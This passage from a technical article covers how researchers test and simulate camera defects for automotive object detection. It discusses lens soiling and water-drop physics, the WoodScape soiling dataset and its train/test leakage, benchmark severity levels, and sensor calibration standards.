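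These results compare ISPs, so they don't measure how much a detector's score changes when a defect is inserted in the raw image instead of the finished one. To measure that, a tester would have to apply the same defect at matched strength to both. RAW-Bench also simplifies some defects. It blurs images after demosaicing, and it creates moiré by laying a striped pattern over the picture, whereas real moiré appears only where the scene contains fine detail.

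As with lens blur, training on the defect made a large difference, and it mattered more than the choice of ISP. With demosaicing only, a detector trained on clean images scored 0.444 under flare and 0.380 under defocus, while detectors trained on those defects scored 0.840 and 0.745. The gap was small for sensor noise, where the detector trained on clean images scored 0.829 and the one trained on noise scored 0.862.

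Cui and colleagues built RAW-Adapter to improve on fixed ISPs. This small network sets the gain, denoising, white balance and colour correction for each image, and passes its intermediate results to the detector. When the training data matched the test data, it usually scored at or near the top. When trained only on clean images, it did worse than plain demosaiced data under overexposure (0.633 against 0.805) and fog (0.474 against 0.547). An ISP that adapts to each image can apparently apply poor settings when the input is unlike its training data.

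Randomly varying the brightness, colour, blur and noise of the raw training data removed much of this weakness. RAW-Adapter's score rose from 0.633 to 0.789 under overexposure and from 0.323 to 0.648 under defocus, both of which resemble the training changes. Under moiré, which does not resemble them, the score fell slightly, from 0.809 to 0.802.

RAW-Bench also covers colour differences between cameras, which are not faults. A neural network converted the raw colours to those of an iPhone X or a Samsung Galaxy S9. Detection with demosaiced data hardly changed, from 0.877 to 0.872 and 0.875. In a separate test with iPhone XS Max images, the mean IoU of a segmentation network fell from 0.576 to 0.542 with the iPhone X colours and to 0.488 with the Samsung colours. A car that uses the same camera for detection and segmentation therefore needs a separate tuning test for each task.

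## Dirt and water on the lens

A car's forward camera usually looks through a part of the windscreen that the wipers clean. Surround-view cameras sit on the outside of the body, where mud, dust, water and ice collect on the lens. Some cars run a soiling detector and spray the lens with warm water when it triggers. A tester therefore needs to measure how well object detection works with a soiled lens and whether the car detects the soiling.

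### How dirt dims the image

A driving camera focuses on objects metres away, so dirt on its front glass is far out of focus. Light from each distant point arrives as a parallel beam as wide as the entrance pupil, the aperture as seen from the front of the lens. A speck smaller than the pupil blocks only part of each beam, so it dims the scene behind it without hiding anything. A speck 0.5 mm wide in front of a 2 mm pupil blocks (0.5/2)², or about 6%, of the light. After the display curve, the pixel value of a mid-grey surface falls only from 117 to 114.

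The dim patch is much larger than a sharp image of the speck would be. A speck of width *s* at a distance *d* in front of a pupil of width *D* affects beams within an angle of about (*s* + *D*)/*d*. If the speck above is 10 mm in front of the pupil, this angle is 0.25 radians, or 14 degrees. A fisheye camera that spreads 190 degrees over 1,280 pixels has 6.7 pixels per degree, so the speck leaves a faint patch 96 pixels wide.

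A splash of mud wider than the pupil can block whole beams. If the mud is 5 mm wide, its shadow has a completely dark core about 17 degrees, or 116 pixels, wide. Around this core, the shadow fades out across a border *D*/*d*, or 77 pixels, wide. Every large patch of dirt at this distance has a border of the same width, whatever its shape. A mask with a sharp outline therefore gives a network an edge that real dirt on this lens can't produce.

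The same dirt affects cameras differently, partly because their pupils differ in size. The pupil's diameter is the focal length divided by the f-number, so a 16 mm lens at f/1.8 has a pupil of 8.9 mm, and a 0.5 mm speck blocks 0.3% of the light entering it. A tester who copies a dirt pattern from one camera to another should start from the dirt's size on the glass and recalculate its shadow for the new camera.

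### How water bends light

A water drop on flat glass absorbs very little light but bends it, acting as a small lens with a focal length of *R*/(*n* − 1), where *R* is the radius of curvature of the drop's surface and *n*, the refractive index of water, is 1.33. A drop 4 mm wide and 1 mm high has *R* = 2.5 mm and a focal length of about 7.6 mm. It spreads the beam for a single pixel, which is 2 mm wide at the pupil, over 2/7.6 radians, or 15 degrees of the scene. Each pixel then records the average colour of a large area, so a distant pedestrian can disappear behind the drop.

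The drop also turns the scene upside down and shrinks it. On a glass pane 20 cm in front of the camera, the drop's image is about 25 times smaller than the direct view, so objects seen through the drop appear to move about 25 times more slowly and in the opposite direction. *I Can See Clearly Now* (Porav, Bruls and Newman, 2019) describes earlier research with a similar figure, which detected drops by looking for motion 20 to 30 times slower than in the scene. Real drops also have a dark band around their edges, and gravity pulls them out of their round shape.

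### Blending soiling into an image

One formula covers both opaque and translucent soiling:

*L*′ = (1 − α) *L* + α (τ *L*ᵦ + *S*)

Here *L* is the clean light at a pixel and *L*′ is the light through the soiled lens. The coverage α is the share of the pixel's beam that hits the soiling, and τ is the share of that light the soiling transmits. *L*ᵦ is the scene as blurred or displaced by the soiling. *S* is light that the soiling scatters into the lens from elsewhere, such as sunlight on dust. For opaque mud, τ is 0. For clear water, τ is close to 1 and *S* is close to 0, so the effect comes from the blur or displacement in *L*ᵦ.

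A program can compute α by drawing the dirt as it lies on the glass and convolving this map with a disk the size of the pupil. This produces the soft borders automatically. The same blurring makes fine dust look like haze. If grains much smaller than the pupil cover 20% of the glass evenly, α is about 0.2 in every pixel and no single grain is visible.

Light scattered by dirt on a lens often does more harm than the dimming. Suppose dust blocks 20% of the light and scatters enough sunlight to add 0.1 of full scale to every pixel. A dark coat at 0.05 becomes 0.14, while a bright wall at 0.5 stays at 0.5. The wall goes from ten times as bright as the coat to less than four times. A longer exposure can make up for the dimming, but it brightens the scattered light along with the scene.

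As with exposure changes and motion blur, dirt should be blended into the image in linear light, before clipping and noise are applied. Blending the final pixel values instead makes the dirt look too dark. It also turns a street lamp that was clipped in the photograph grey behind the dirt, where a real lamp might stay white.

Soiling also changes the camera's exposure. If mud blackens half the frame, the mean brightness halves, and a controller that keeps the mean fixed doubles the exposure. The clean half of the image is then too bright. Simulating the mud with a mask on a finished photograph leaves the clean half unchanged, which may make the test too easy.

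### WoodScape's soiling labels

Most public work on soiled car cameras uses Valeo's fisheye dataset, WoodScape. Yogamani and colleagues recorded it with four one-megapixel cameras, each with a 190-degree horizontal field of view, and labelled 5,000 images for soiling. To collect such images, Valeo's engineers put a random pattern of soiling on the lens, drove the car for a while, and repeated the process. The dirt is real, but because the engineers applied it, its patterns and quantities don't show how often lenses get dirty in normal use.

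The labels describe how well a person can see through the soiling, not what it is made of. In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) call a region opaque if nobody could tell what is behind it, and transparent if it looks blurred or deformed but the colours of the scene still come through. Mud is usually opaque and water usually transparent, but the recordings contain many regions of "opaque" water. The labels for the published images also include a semi-transparent class between these two.

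Annotators outline each soiled region with a rough polygon. A program then divides the image into rectangular tiles and calculates the fraction of each tile that the polygons cover. Tiles suit these labels because people can't trace the soft edges of soiling exactly, and a cleaning system needs only the dirt's approximate location.

SoilingNet predicts whether each image tile contains opaque soiling, transparent soiling, both or neither. The network shares its first layers with an object detector and a segmentation network, which saves computation in the car. The team collected 76,448 images by taking every tenth frame from short videos, and about half show a clean lens. With 64 × 64-pixel tiles, recall was about 99% or higher for all four cameras, but precision was only 59% to 71%. The resulting false alarms waste washer water. The network often mistook motion blur for transparent soiling.

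*TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) divides each image into a grid of 4 × 4 tiles and estimates how much of each tile's area is clean and how much is covered by opaque, semi-transparent or transparent soiling. If a tile's scores are 47% clean, 35% opaque, 13% semi-transparent and 5% transparent, a classifier that picks the highest score labels the tile clean, and the car doesn't wash the lens. With the estimated shares, the 53% soiling can trigger the washer. The study used 105,987 images, and the root-mean-square error in the estimated shares was about 0.1 for every class.

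The network classified clean and opaque tiles well but was less accurate on the classes between them. When assigning one class per tile, it correctly classified 91% of clean tiles, 89% of opaque ones, 70% of semi-transparent ones and 58% of transparent ones. On the left camera, it correctly classified only 24% of transparent tiles. Das and colleagues report that annotators also disagree about these intermediate classes, and that the network often confused clouds and sun glare with opaque soiling.

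### Near-identical frames in training and test sets

Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) report in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that the 5,000 published images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames from the same camera and scene. The original division into 4,000 training and 1,000 test images splits these runs, which causes data leakage because a network trains on frames almost identical to the test frames.

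Leakage raises test scores because a network can memorise images instead of learning a general rule. Suppose a network is trained on six labelled frames with the same mud splash and tested on a seventh. It only has to recognise the splash and repeat the label, which it can do even if it would fail on new mud. It can also repeat the annotator's mistakes, which the test will count as correct if the seventh frame's label contains them too.

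Assigning individual frames to the test set at random affects nearly every test image. If the test set holds a fifth of the images, the chance that all six companions of a test frame also land there is 0.2⁶, or less than one in ten thousand. The problem is worse for soiling than for a normal driving dataset, where the traffic changes from one frame to the next, because dried mud stays in the same pixels for a whole recording. The Valeo teams kept only every tenth or fifteenth frame, which separates the images by a third or half of a second but leaves the mud in the same place.

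Das and colleagues noticed something similar in their larger dataset. Random changes to the training images, which normally help a network generalise, lowered its validation scores. They suspected that the scenes were so alike that the network scored better by memorising them.

Beránek and colleagues made a new split that keeps each run together, with 4,503 images for training and 497 for testing. They also inspected the labels and found obvious errors, such as a polygon that stops partway across the soiling, in 685 images, and blurred class boundaries in another 519. In about 1,375 images, the same kind of soiling was marked transparent in one label and semi-transparent in another. If these groups don't overlap, they make up just over half of the dataset.

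The team rewrote the definitions to reduce the confusion. In a transparent region, colours may shift and objects may blur, but lines keep their shape. In a semi-transparent region, lines bend or colours become unrecognisable, though objects remain visible. One expert then removed doubtful images from the training data in three increasingly strict steps.

Nine segmentation networks trained on the new split labelled between 91.2% and 94.0% of test pixels correctly, and FPNet scored highest. Removing the images with clear errors and ambiguous boundaries cut the training pixels by about a third but left accuracy roughly the same. The strictest cleaning removed two thirds of the pixels, and most networks then did clearly worse. The team didn't clean the test labels, so a network trained on better labels could be marked wrong for correct predictions.

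The 497 test images also fall into only about 65 separate runs, so the differences of a point or two between the networks mean little. FPNet's accuracy varied from 93.0% to 94.5% when the team changed the network's size or training.

FPNet's 94.0% and TiledSoilingNet's 87.4% measure different tasks, although Beránek and colleagues compare them and conclude that segmentation is superior. They treat TiledSoilingNet's tiles as blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, but Das and colleagues divided the whole image into a 4 × 4 grid of tiles, each of which would measure 320 × 200 pixels in a 1,280 × 800 image. The test images also differed. About two thirds of Das and colleagues' test tiles were clean, compared with 39% of the pixels in the published dataset. Beránek and colleagues also don't measure how much the leakage had raised earlier scores, which would require training and testing the same network on both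 the old split and the new one.

Simulated soiling can cause leakage too. If the program pastes the same 50 mud masks into the training and test images, a network can learn those 50 shapes. The masks need a training/test split separate from the one for the scenes.

### Pasted masks

The simplest simulations draw soiling on a clean photograph. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a tool for testing systems that map their surroundings while tracking their own position, draws particles as dark out-of-focus spots. The user sets the number, radius, opacity and colour of the particles, and the standard tests use from 15 to 150 of them. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) represents each dust grain as a dip in brightness shaped like a two-dimensional bell curve, and randomly varies the depth and shape of the dips.

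Both methods correctly produce soft spots. For a speck much smaller than the pupil, a disk with a nearly flat centre is more accurate than a bell curve, because the speck blocks the same amount of light wherever it lies within the beam. These programs let testers set size and opacity independently, but in a real camera the two are linked. With the 2 mm pupil from earlier, even a fully opaque 0.5 mm speck darkens the image by at most about 6%, so this lens can't produce the small black spots that the programs allow.

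Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) offer a larger set of masks in *Descriptor*, the paper introducing Occluded nuScenes. They applied four effects to nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with six cameras, five radars and a laser scanner. All four operate on finished pixel values from 0 to 255.

The program simulates dirt by placing randomly scaled and rotated patches on a 10 × 10 grid, making them stronger in bright areas, and adding their values to the image. Real dirt lets through only a fraction of the light, so its effect is multiplicative. If the patches subtract 100 from a bright sky at 230 and a dark road at 60, the sky drops to 130 and the road turns black. Dirt that blocks half the light would leave them at about 168 and 44, so a person on the road might still be visible.

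The water effect smears the whole image in one direction and then blends in pictures of drops. This blurs the clear glass between the drops and doesn't simulate how the drops bend light, so the result may resemble a wet film but not separate raindrops. The scratch effect blends in scratch textures from the internet, which look sharp unless the program blurs them to match the lens.

The fourth effect uses soiling outlines from WoodScape as masks for a translucent haze. The program softens the mask, blurs the masked part of the image and adds it to the unmasked remainder. The middle of a large patch becomes blurred but no darker, even where the outline marked opaque mud. Blurring the masked part also blurs the mask a second time, and the formula doesn't adjust the remainder to match. If both blurs have the same width, a plain wall becomes up to 8% darker just inside the patch and up to 8% brighter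 just outside it.

Kumar and colleagues judged realism by eye, without comparing the simulated images to photographs taken through dirty lenses. They measured the strength of each effect with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The dirt lowered SSIM by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88 at its three settings, and the water lowered it by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45. By this measure, the first two water settings are almost the same, and the strongest dirt leaves very little of the image's structure. The WoodScape haze lowered SSIM by only 0.07.

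### Generated soiling in *Let's Get Dirty*

Neural networks can also learn the appearance of soiling from photographs. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019) developed such a method at Valeo for *Let's Get Dirty*. Their basic pipeline has four steps:

1. CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate between two collections of unmatched images, turns a clean photograph into a soiled one.
2. A segmentation network trained on WoodScape's polygons finds the soiling in the result.
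3. A filter softens this mask, and another network enlarges the output, because CycleGAN works at a quarter of the original width and height.
4. The program blends the generated soiling into the original photograph through the mask.

The last step is necessary because CycleGAN alters the whole image, including areas that should stay clean. The blending has the same form as the formula for opaque soiling, with the mask as α, but it uses finished pixel values. The mask also serves as an automatic label for the soiling. These labels reached a mean IoU of 93.2% against manual annotation on a sample of the images.

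The basic pipeline doesn't suit water, because it can't bend the light from the rest of the scene, and it gives the user no control over the soiling pattern. A second version, DirtyGAN, therefore adds a network that learns the shapes of the polygons and encodes each as a short list of numbers. Averaging the lists of two real shapes produces a new shape between them, and moving gradually from one list to the other produces an animated mask. DirtyGAN then changes only the area inside the shape. Uřičář and colleagues suggest using these animated masks for moving water. The mask would move as water does, but the network would still generate the refraction rather than calculate it from the scene behind the drop.

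They used the basic pipeline to add soiling to 10,000 WoodScape images, called the result Dirty WoodScape, and made a similar version of the street dataset Cityscapes. People without experience of car cameras couldn't tell the generated soiling from real soiling. Experts sometimes could, because of small artefacts or unfamiliar patterns.

Uřičář and colleagues trained soiling detectors on various mixtures of real and generated images and tested them on 2,000 real ones. A detector trained on 8,000 real images scored 73.95%, and one trained on 8,000 generated images scored 47.41%. Generated soiling can therefore look real to most people but lack much of what a network needs to learn. The team attributes the lower score to a lack of variety in the generated images.

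Adding the generated images to the real ones raised the score to 91.71%, a far larger gain than from simple changes such as flipping the real images. The generated soiling clearly helps training, but the generator learned from real WoodScape images. If these included the 2,000 test images, or neighbouring frames from the same recordings, part of the gain would come from leakage.

### Simulated water drops

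Porav and colleagues model the refraction that the other methods leave out. For every point on a drop, their program stores a horizontal bend, a vertical bend and the thickness of the water. To colour a pixel inside the drop, it multiplies the two bends by the thickness to get an offset, then copies the colour at that offset from the pixel in the photograph. Each drop therefore contains a distorted picture of the actual scene.

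The program scatters drops of random width and height over the image and merges those that are close together. In a video, drops up to 4 mm wide stay in place and larger ones can slide down. A real drop may cover the same part of the frame for many seconds, but a simulator that instead draws a new pattern for every frame makes each part of the scene visible to a tracking system again a moment later.

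The model assumes a pinhole camera, so it leaves out the blur that a real camera's aperture gives the drops. Unless the program adds this blur afterwards, the small images inside the drops are too sharp. The program can also use only the light in the photograph, while a real drop can bend light into the camera from a lamp or a bright sky outside the frame.

The paper and its successors also provide real data for water. *Stereo Waterdrop Removal with Row-wise Dilated Attention* (2021), for example, provides 837 stereo pairs from 129 scenes. Its method removes drops by combining the two views. This works because a drop rarely hides the same object from both cameras. A simulated stereo camera therefore needs different drops on each lens. Copying one pattern to both would remove the information a second camera normally provides.

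### Measured losses on simulated soiling

These tests used networks that had no special training for soiling, or at least none that the papers mention. The scores are percentages.

| Source and images | Task and score | Clean | Soiled | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uřičář and colleagues, Dirty WoodScape | Segmentation, mean IoU | 56.6 | 34.8 | 39% |
| Uřičář and colleagues, Dirty Cityscapes | Segmentation, mean IoU | 38.1 | 26.6 | 30% |
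| Porav and colleagues, Cityscapes with drops | Segmentation, mean IoU | 69.2 | 40.5 | 41% |
| Porav and colleagues, CamVid with drops | Road markings, IoU | 55.1 | 27.9 | 49% |
| Kumar and colleagues, SimpleBEV | Vehicle segmentation, IoU | 47.4 | 34.3 | 28% |
| Kumar and colleagues, BEVCar | Map segmentation, mean IoU | 70.9 | 60.1 | 15% |
| Kumar and colleagues, BEVFusion | Object detection, mAP | 56.6 | 48.6 | 14% |

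The losses are large, but they don't show which kind of soiling is most dangerous. Each study used its own amount of soiling, and nobody matched these amounts to each other or to real lenses. The networks also differed in how well they did on clean Cityscapes images, where the segmentation network from *Let's Get Dirty* scored 38.1 and Porav and colleagues' network scored 69.2.

The three networks that Kumar and colleagues tested produce an overhead map of the car's surroundings. BEVFusion also uses a laser scanner, which may explain its smaller drop in performance if the scanner's data were intact. The paper gives only one score per network for soiled images, so it doesn't show whether dirt, water, haze or scratches caused the drop.

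If the correct label behind opaque mud is still "road" or "car", the segmentation score falls even when the network labels every visible pixel correctly. *Let's Get Dirty* describes soiled areas as an unknown class at one point, but also describes training a network to guess what lies behind them, so it is unclear how much of the 39% loss comes from hidden pixels. Testers should report a separate score for the clean areas to show whether the soiling also makes the network label those less accurately.

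The same rule applies to an object detector's bounding boxes. A car completely hidden by mud on the lens shouldn't count as an ordinary miss, but a test of the whole vehicle still has to check that the software treats the blocked area as unknown instead of empty.

As with other defects, training on soiled images recovered much of the loss. On Dirty WoodScape, it raised the segmentation score from 34.8 to 48.2 but lowered the score on clean images from 56.6 to 52.1. Porav and colleagues raised their score on Cityscapes images with water drops from 40.5 to 61.1.

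### Real and simulated drops on the same scenes

Uřičář and colleagues explain that few studies measure the effect of real soiling because this requires a clean version of the same image, and a single camera can't record both at once. Porav and colleagues solved this for water by placing two cameras 29 mm apart behind a clear acrylic chamber. One half of the chamber stays dry, while a nozzle sprays the other half with streaks of water and drops 1 to 8 mm wide. They drove this rig around Oxford, recorded about 50,000 pairs of images and selected 4,818. They labelled the road markings in 500 test images.

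The researchers then added simulated drops to the dry images, which gave them the same scenes with real and with simulated water. They tested how well a network trained on clear images could find the road markings.

| Measure | Dry lens | Real drops | Simulated drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.627 | 0.512 | 0.364 |
| Recall | 0.918 | 0.628 | 0.595 |
| IoU | 0.594 | 0.396 | 0.287 |
| IoU after training with rainy images | not applicable | 0.434 | 0.541 |
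| PSNR compared with the dry image (dB) | not applicable | 13.02 | 16.80 |

The simulated drops lowered IoU by 0.307 and the real ones by 0.198, so the simulation overstated the loss by about 55%. Most of the difference is in precision, since the network missed a similar share of the markings in both cases but reported many more false ones behind simulated drops. This is probably because the pinhole model draws small, sharp copies of bright objects inside the drops, which could resemble road paint. Real drops blur these copies.

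Measured by PSNR, the real drops changed the image more than the simulated ones, with about 2.4 times the mean squared error, yet they harmed the network's performance less. Adjusting the simulation to match the real drops' PSNR would have made the simulated drops stronger and probably moved the network's score even further from the real result.

Part of the PSNR gap comes from misalignment rather than water. The real wet and dry images come from two lenses in slightly different positions, while each simulated image is made from the same dry image it is compared with. If the labels came from the dry view, misalignment could also lower the IoU with real drops, in which case the harm from real water is even smaller than it appears in the table.

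Training with rainy images widened the difference, raising IoU by 0.254 on simulated drops but by only 0.038 on real ones. The simulated drops follow one simple model, which a network can apparently learn, while real drops vary more in shape, thickness and focus. A network that does well on simulated rain after such training may therefore still fail in real rain.

Porav and colleagues didn't match the drops in this comparison, so the simulated images may have more or larger drops over the road, which would explain part of the lower score. The spray also differs from a storm. According to the Valeo team behind SoilingNet, heavy rain hits an exposed lens hard, and slowly dripping water doesn't reproduce its appearance. Even real drops vary greatly between datasets. In an older set of photographs taken through a wet glass pane, the PSNR of the wet images was 24.09 dB, 11 dB higher than in the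 Oxford recordings.

No study seems to have compared real and simulated soiling using the same dirt pattern on the same scene. This wouldn't be difficult for dry dirt. A tester could point the soiled camera at an evenly lit screen in a dark room and divide the raw image by one taken after cleaning, which gives a map of the share of light that reaches each pixel. A paired rig like the one in Oxford could record the street through the soiled lens and a clean one. Applying the map to the clean images would produce simulated images with the same dirt, and any remaining difference between the detector's results on the real and simulated images would come from scattered sunlight, blur or the camera model. Water would need a patterned screen, because a clear drop can leave an even surface looking almost unchanged.

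## How strong a simulated defect should be

A detector may work under a slight blur and fail under a strong one, so a test result means little unless it is reported with the strength of the defect. Most benchmarks offer five numbered severity levels, but each program defines them in its own way. The number only gives a level's place in a list, so "severity 3" noise and "severity 3" blur may differ in strength.

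### The levels of ImageNet-C and COCO-C

The five levels became standard with ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet pictures at five levels each, because a defect such as noise can be harmless or destructive depending on its strength. Some corruptions are also harder than others. To adjust for this, they added up a network's error rates *E* over the five levels *s* of a corruption and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

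corruption error = Σₛ *E*ₛ(network) / Σₛ *E*ₛ(AlexNet)

ResNet-50's average of 76.7% means it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average over corruptions weighted by their real-world frequency, but their benchmark gives each corruption equal weight and adds up the errors at each severity level without weighting them.

COCO-C applies the same corruptions to detection and averages AP over them. If one detector scores 0.40 at levels 1 and 2 and 0.10 at levels 3 to 5, and another scores 0.22 at every level, both average 0.22. But for a camera whose noise never exceeds level 2, the first detector scores almost twice as high.

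Even within one benchmark, the same level can mean different defect strengths. At level 3, ImageNet-C's code adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 to full-size images, where 1 is the full brightness range. The copy of that code in the software library YAMLE uses 0.12 for 64-pixel images. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models, leaves out level 5, the highest, because it often hides the object completely.

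### Measuring what each level does

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* shows how much the levels differ. Becker and colleagues collected 59 defect programs from three families: 19 in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from research on image quality, and the 16 camera and circuit faults. They classified each program by cause and effect. The cause is the stage where the defect arises, which can be the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing, or data transfer. The effect is what appears in the picture, such as noise, blur or a colour shift. Defocus and excessive denoising, for example, have the same effect but different causes.

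They kept the original levels and measured how much each one changes COCO photographs, using PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. LPIPS compares two images through the internal features of a neural network, and a higher value means a larger difference. The table gives PSNR in decibels for some of the defects. A lower PSNR means a stronger defect, and 50 dB stands for an unchanged image.

| Defect and family | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
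|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur, image quality | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Colour saturation, ImageNet-C | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| Elastic distortion, ImageNet-C | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| Wrong tone curve, camera faults | 14.5 | 29.8 | 16.6 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
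| Wrong white balance, camera faults | 29.9 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 28.1 | 27.3 |

Two programs named "Gaussian blur" differ by 4.5 dB at level 3, and one of them leaves the image unchanged at level 1. On some scales, a higher level doesn't always mean a stronger defect. Elastic distortion changes the image more at level 1 than at level 5, and level 2 of the tone-curve fault is nearly harmless, probably because its setting happens to be close to the correct curve. A plot of detector scores against these levels would show the scores recovering at some higher levels only because the defect is weaker there.

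The measurements can also reveal faulty software. JPEG compression in the image-quality family scores 4.9 dB at level 1 and 0.5 dB at level 5. Replacing a photograph with plain mid-grey can't score below 6 dB, because no pixel would be wrong by more than half the range. Compression can hardly do more damage than that, so the program probably confuses two ranges of pixel values. Another five programs in this family stay at 50 dB at every level, which means they leave the image almost unchanged. Becker and colleagues report that ImageNet-C corruptions generally harm a detector more than image-quality ones at the same level. If the detector tests used the same code, these five programs explain part of that difference.

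The SSIM values need similar caution. At level 5, the two Gaussian blurs are close in PSNR and LPIPS, yet SSIM falls by 0.032 for one and 0.393 for the other. The two tables probably use different versions of SSIM.

PSNR doesn't measure difficulty for a network either. At level 3, Gaussian and shot noise have almost the same PSNR on COCO, 15.8 and 15.6 dB. But in *SwordBench*, Gaussian noise visibly lowered the accuracy of the image-text model CLIP starting at level 3, while shot noise did so only at level 4 and above. Shot noise leaves dark areas cleaner, which may explain the difference.

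### What a failure at level 3 tells a tester

For noise, PSNR converts directly into a standard deviation σ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and clipping is ignored, the mean squared error is σ², so

PSNR = −20 log₁₀ σ

Noise of 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels out of 255, gives 40 dB. The 15.8 dB at level 3 corresponds to a σ of 0.16, or 41 grey levels, which is sixteen times as strong. (The code adds 0.18, and clipping at black and white removes the rest.)

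If a detector fails at level 3, its breaking point for this kind of noise is probably below 0.16. It might still pass at 0.01, but the benchmark can't test this because its lowest setting, level 1, is 0.08. A pass at level 3 is more useful, because the detector would very likely pass at 0.01 too. But that result applies only to independent noise, not to the blotches that a denoiser leaves.

The sensor model relates these noise levels to the number of electrons each pixel collects. With 3 electrons of read noise, the display curve applied and no denoising, a mid-grey surface has noise of 0.01 in the finished image when each pixel collects about 440 electrons, and noise of 0.16 when each collects about 5.

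### Physical units

A tester can avoid arbitrary levels by varying a quantity that someone can measure on a real camera or vehicle.

| Defect | Quantity to vary | Where to find its range |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Electrons per pixel, or light on the scene in lux | Sensor measurements and the darkest roads the system must handle |
| Motion blur | Exposure time and speed across the image | Exposure controller's limits and vehicle speed |
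| Wrong exposure | Ratio of actual to correct exposure | Recordings of the controller at tunnels |
| Lens blur | Wavefront error in wavelengths, for each aberration | Lens tolerances and heat tests |
| Soiling | Share of the lens covered, and how much light gets through | Photographs of lenses on vehicles in service |
| Compression | Bit rate | Encoder settings |

Lux measures the light that falls on a surface. To turn it into electrons, suppose a street lamp lights a mid-grey road at 10 lux. The road reflects 18% of the light, and a lens with f-number *N* passes on 1/(4*N*²) of that. At f/1.8 the sensor receives 0.14 lux. For green light, this is 0.020 microwatts per square centimetre. The camera standard EMVA 1288 gives the number of photons per pixel as

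photons = 50.34 · *A* · *t* · λ · *E*

with the pixel area *A* in square micrometres, the exposure time *t* in milliseconds, the wavelength λ in micrometres and the light *E* in microwatts per square centimetre. A 3-micrometre pixel receives about 51 photons in 10 milliseconds. If it converts 60% of them, it collects 30 electrons and has an SNR of about 4.8.

By the same calculation, the 5 electrons of level 3 correspond to a road lit at about 1.6 lux, and level 1 corresponds to about 4 lux. A failure at level 3 is therefore a failure on a very dark road, with a 10-millisecond exposure and an ISP that brightens the image fully without denoising it. Those conditions may matter for some vehicles, but many readers would imagine daytime camera noise instead.

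### Measuring a camera with EMVA 1288 and IEEE 2020

The European Machine Vision Association's 1288 standard (EMVA, 2021) describes how to measure sensors and cameras. It uses the same method Bhatt and Kaiser used with their poster board, but with a bare sensor and a calibrated light source. Because the tester knows how many photons arrive, they can also calculate the quantum efficiency, the share of photons converted into electrons. With a million pixels, two images are enough to estimate the variance to within about 0.14%.

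A simulator can use most of the results directly:

- The fitted line sets the gain and the noise in darkness.
- The saturation capacity sets the clipping point. It is usually below the full-well capacity, because the converter reaches its highest value first.
- Separate variances for rows, columns and single pixels set the strength of the fixed pattern in each direction.
- Dark current at several temperatures sets the number of dark electrons. Earlier releases assumed that it doubles at a fixed temperature step, but EMVA dropped this rule because many modern sensors no longer follow it.

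Dynamic range has a slightly different definition here, with its lower limit at the signal where SNR equals 1. With 3 electrons of read noise, that limit is 3.5 electrons, so the example pixel's range is 69 dB instead of 70. The standard doesn't yet cover differences in dark current between pixels, so a hot-pixel map needs its own dark frames.

The parameters in the linear version of EMVA 1288 are meaningful only for data that has not been demosaiced, denoised or sharpened. According to *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras*, a growing number of cameras no longer fit the linear model, and a more general version of the standard now covers them. HDR car sensors probably belong to this group.

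EMVA 1288 includes no tests of lens blur or flare. For complete car cameras, IEEE (2025) published the standard IEEE 2020-2024, still widely known by its project name, P2020. In *IEEE 2020*, Imatest, a test company that helped write the standard, lists seven areas it covers: flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range, spatial frequency response (sharpness, measured much like MTF), flicker and contrast. *A review of IEEE P2020 noise metrics* (2022) describes how the noise tests adapt older standards to fisheye lenses, HDR data of 16 to 32 bits, near-infrared light and a wide range of temperatures.

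Most of these results describe the camera's output rather than its parts. A sharpness curve, for example, combines the effects of the lens, the pixels and any sharpening by the ISP. The tester has to photograph the same chart with the simulated camera and adjust its blur until its curve matches the real camera's. Several combinations of blur and sharpening may match, so it helps to set the sensor's parameters from EMVA 1288 measurements first.

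### A worked calibration

Chen, Batagoda and Negrut (2025), in *DiffPhysCam*, describe such a calibration in full. They fitted a simulator to an industrial colour camera with a 5 mm lens, one effect at a time:

1. For vignetting, they averaged 20 photographs of white paper and fitted the fall in brightness towards the corners. The model explained about 60% of the variation.
2. For defocus, they photographed a black-and-white edge at five distances with five focus settings. They measured the width over which brightness drops from 90% to 10%.
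3. For exposure, they built a white box one metre wide, hung four colour charts inside and used 216 combinations of exposure time, aperture and ISO. The average errors were 0.049 for red, 0.063 for green and 0.107 for blue.
4. For noise, they compared the mean and variance of six grey patches.
5. For motion blur, they photographed a spinning black-and-white disk at three speeds and six exposure times.

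The results varied greatly in quality. The width of defocused edges was wrong by 18% on average and 58% at most. The noise results were the worst. Measurements at different camera settings should have fallen on one line but did not, so the team used a single setting and adjusted the result by eye. A tester couldn't use this noise model to find the light level at which a detector fails.

Simulated motion blur matched the real camera's to within 2.4% on average, but only after the team multiplied the simulated exposure time by 1.283. This factor doesn't seem to come from the camera. At a steady speed, brightness should drop from 90% to 10% over 80% of the angle that the disk turns during the exposure. For a 30-millisecond exposure at the lowest speed, this predicts 4.3 degrees, and the camera recorded 4.6. All 18 measurements exceed the simple prediction by only 3% to 8%. The factor therefore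 probably corrects an error in the renderer and would be wrong in another program. A fitted value far from its physical value is worth investigating before relying on it.

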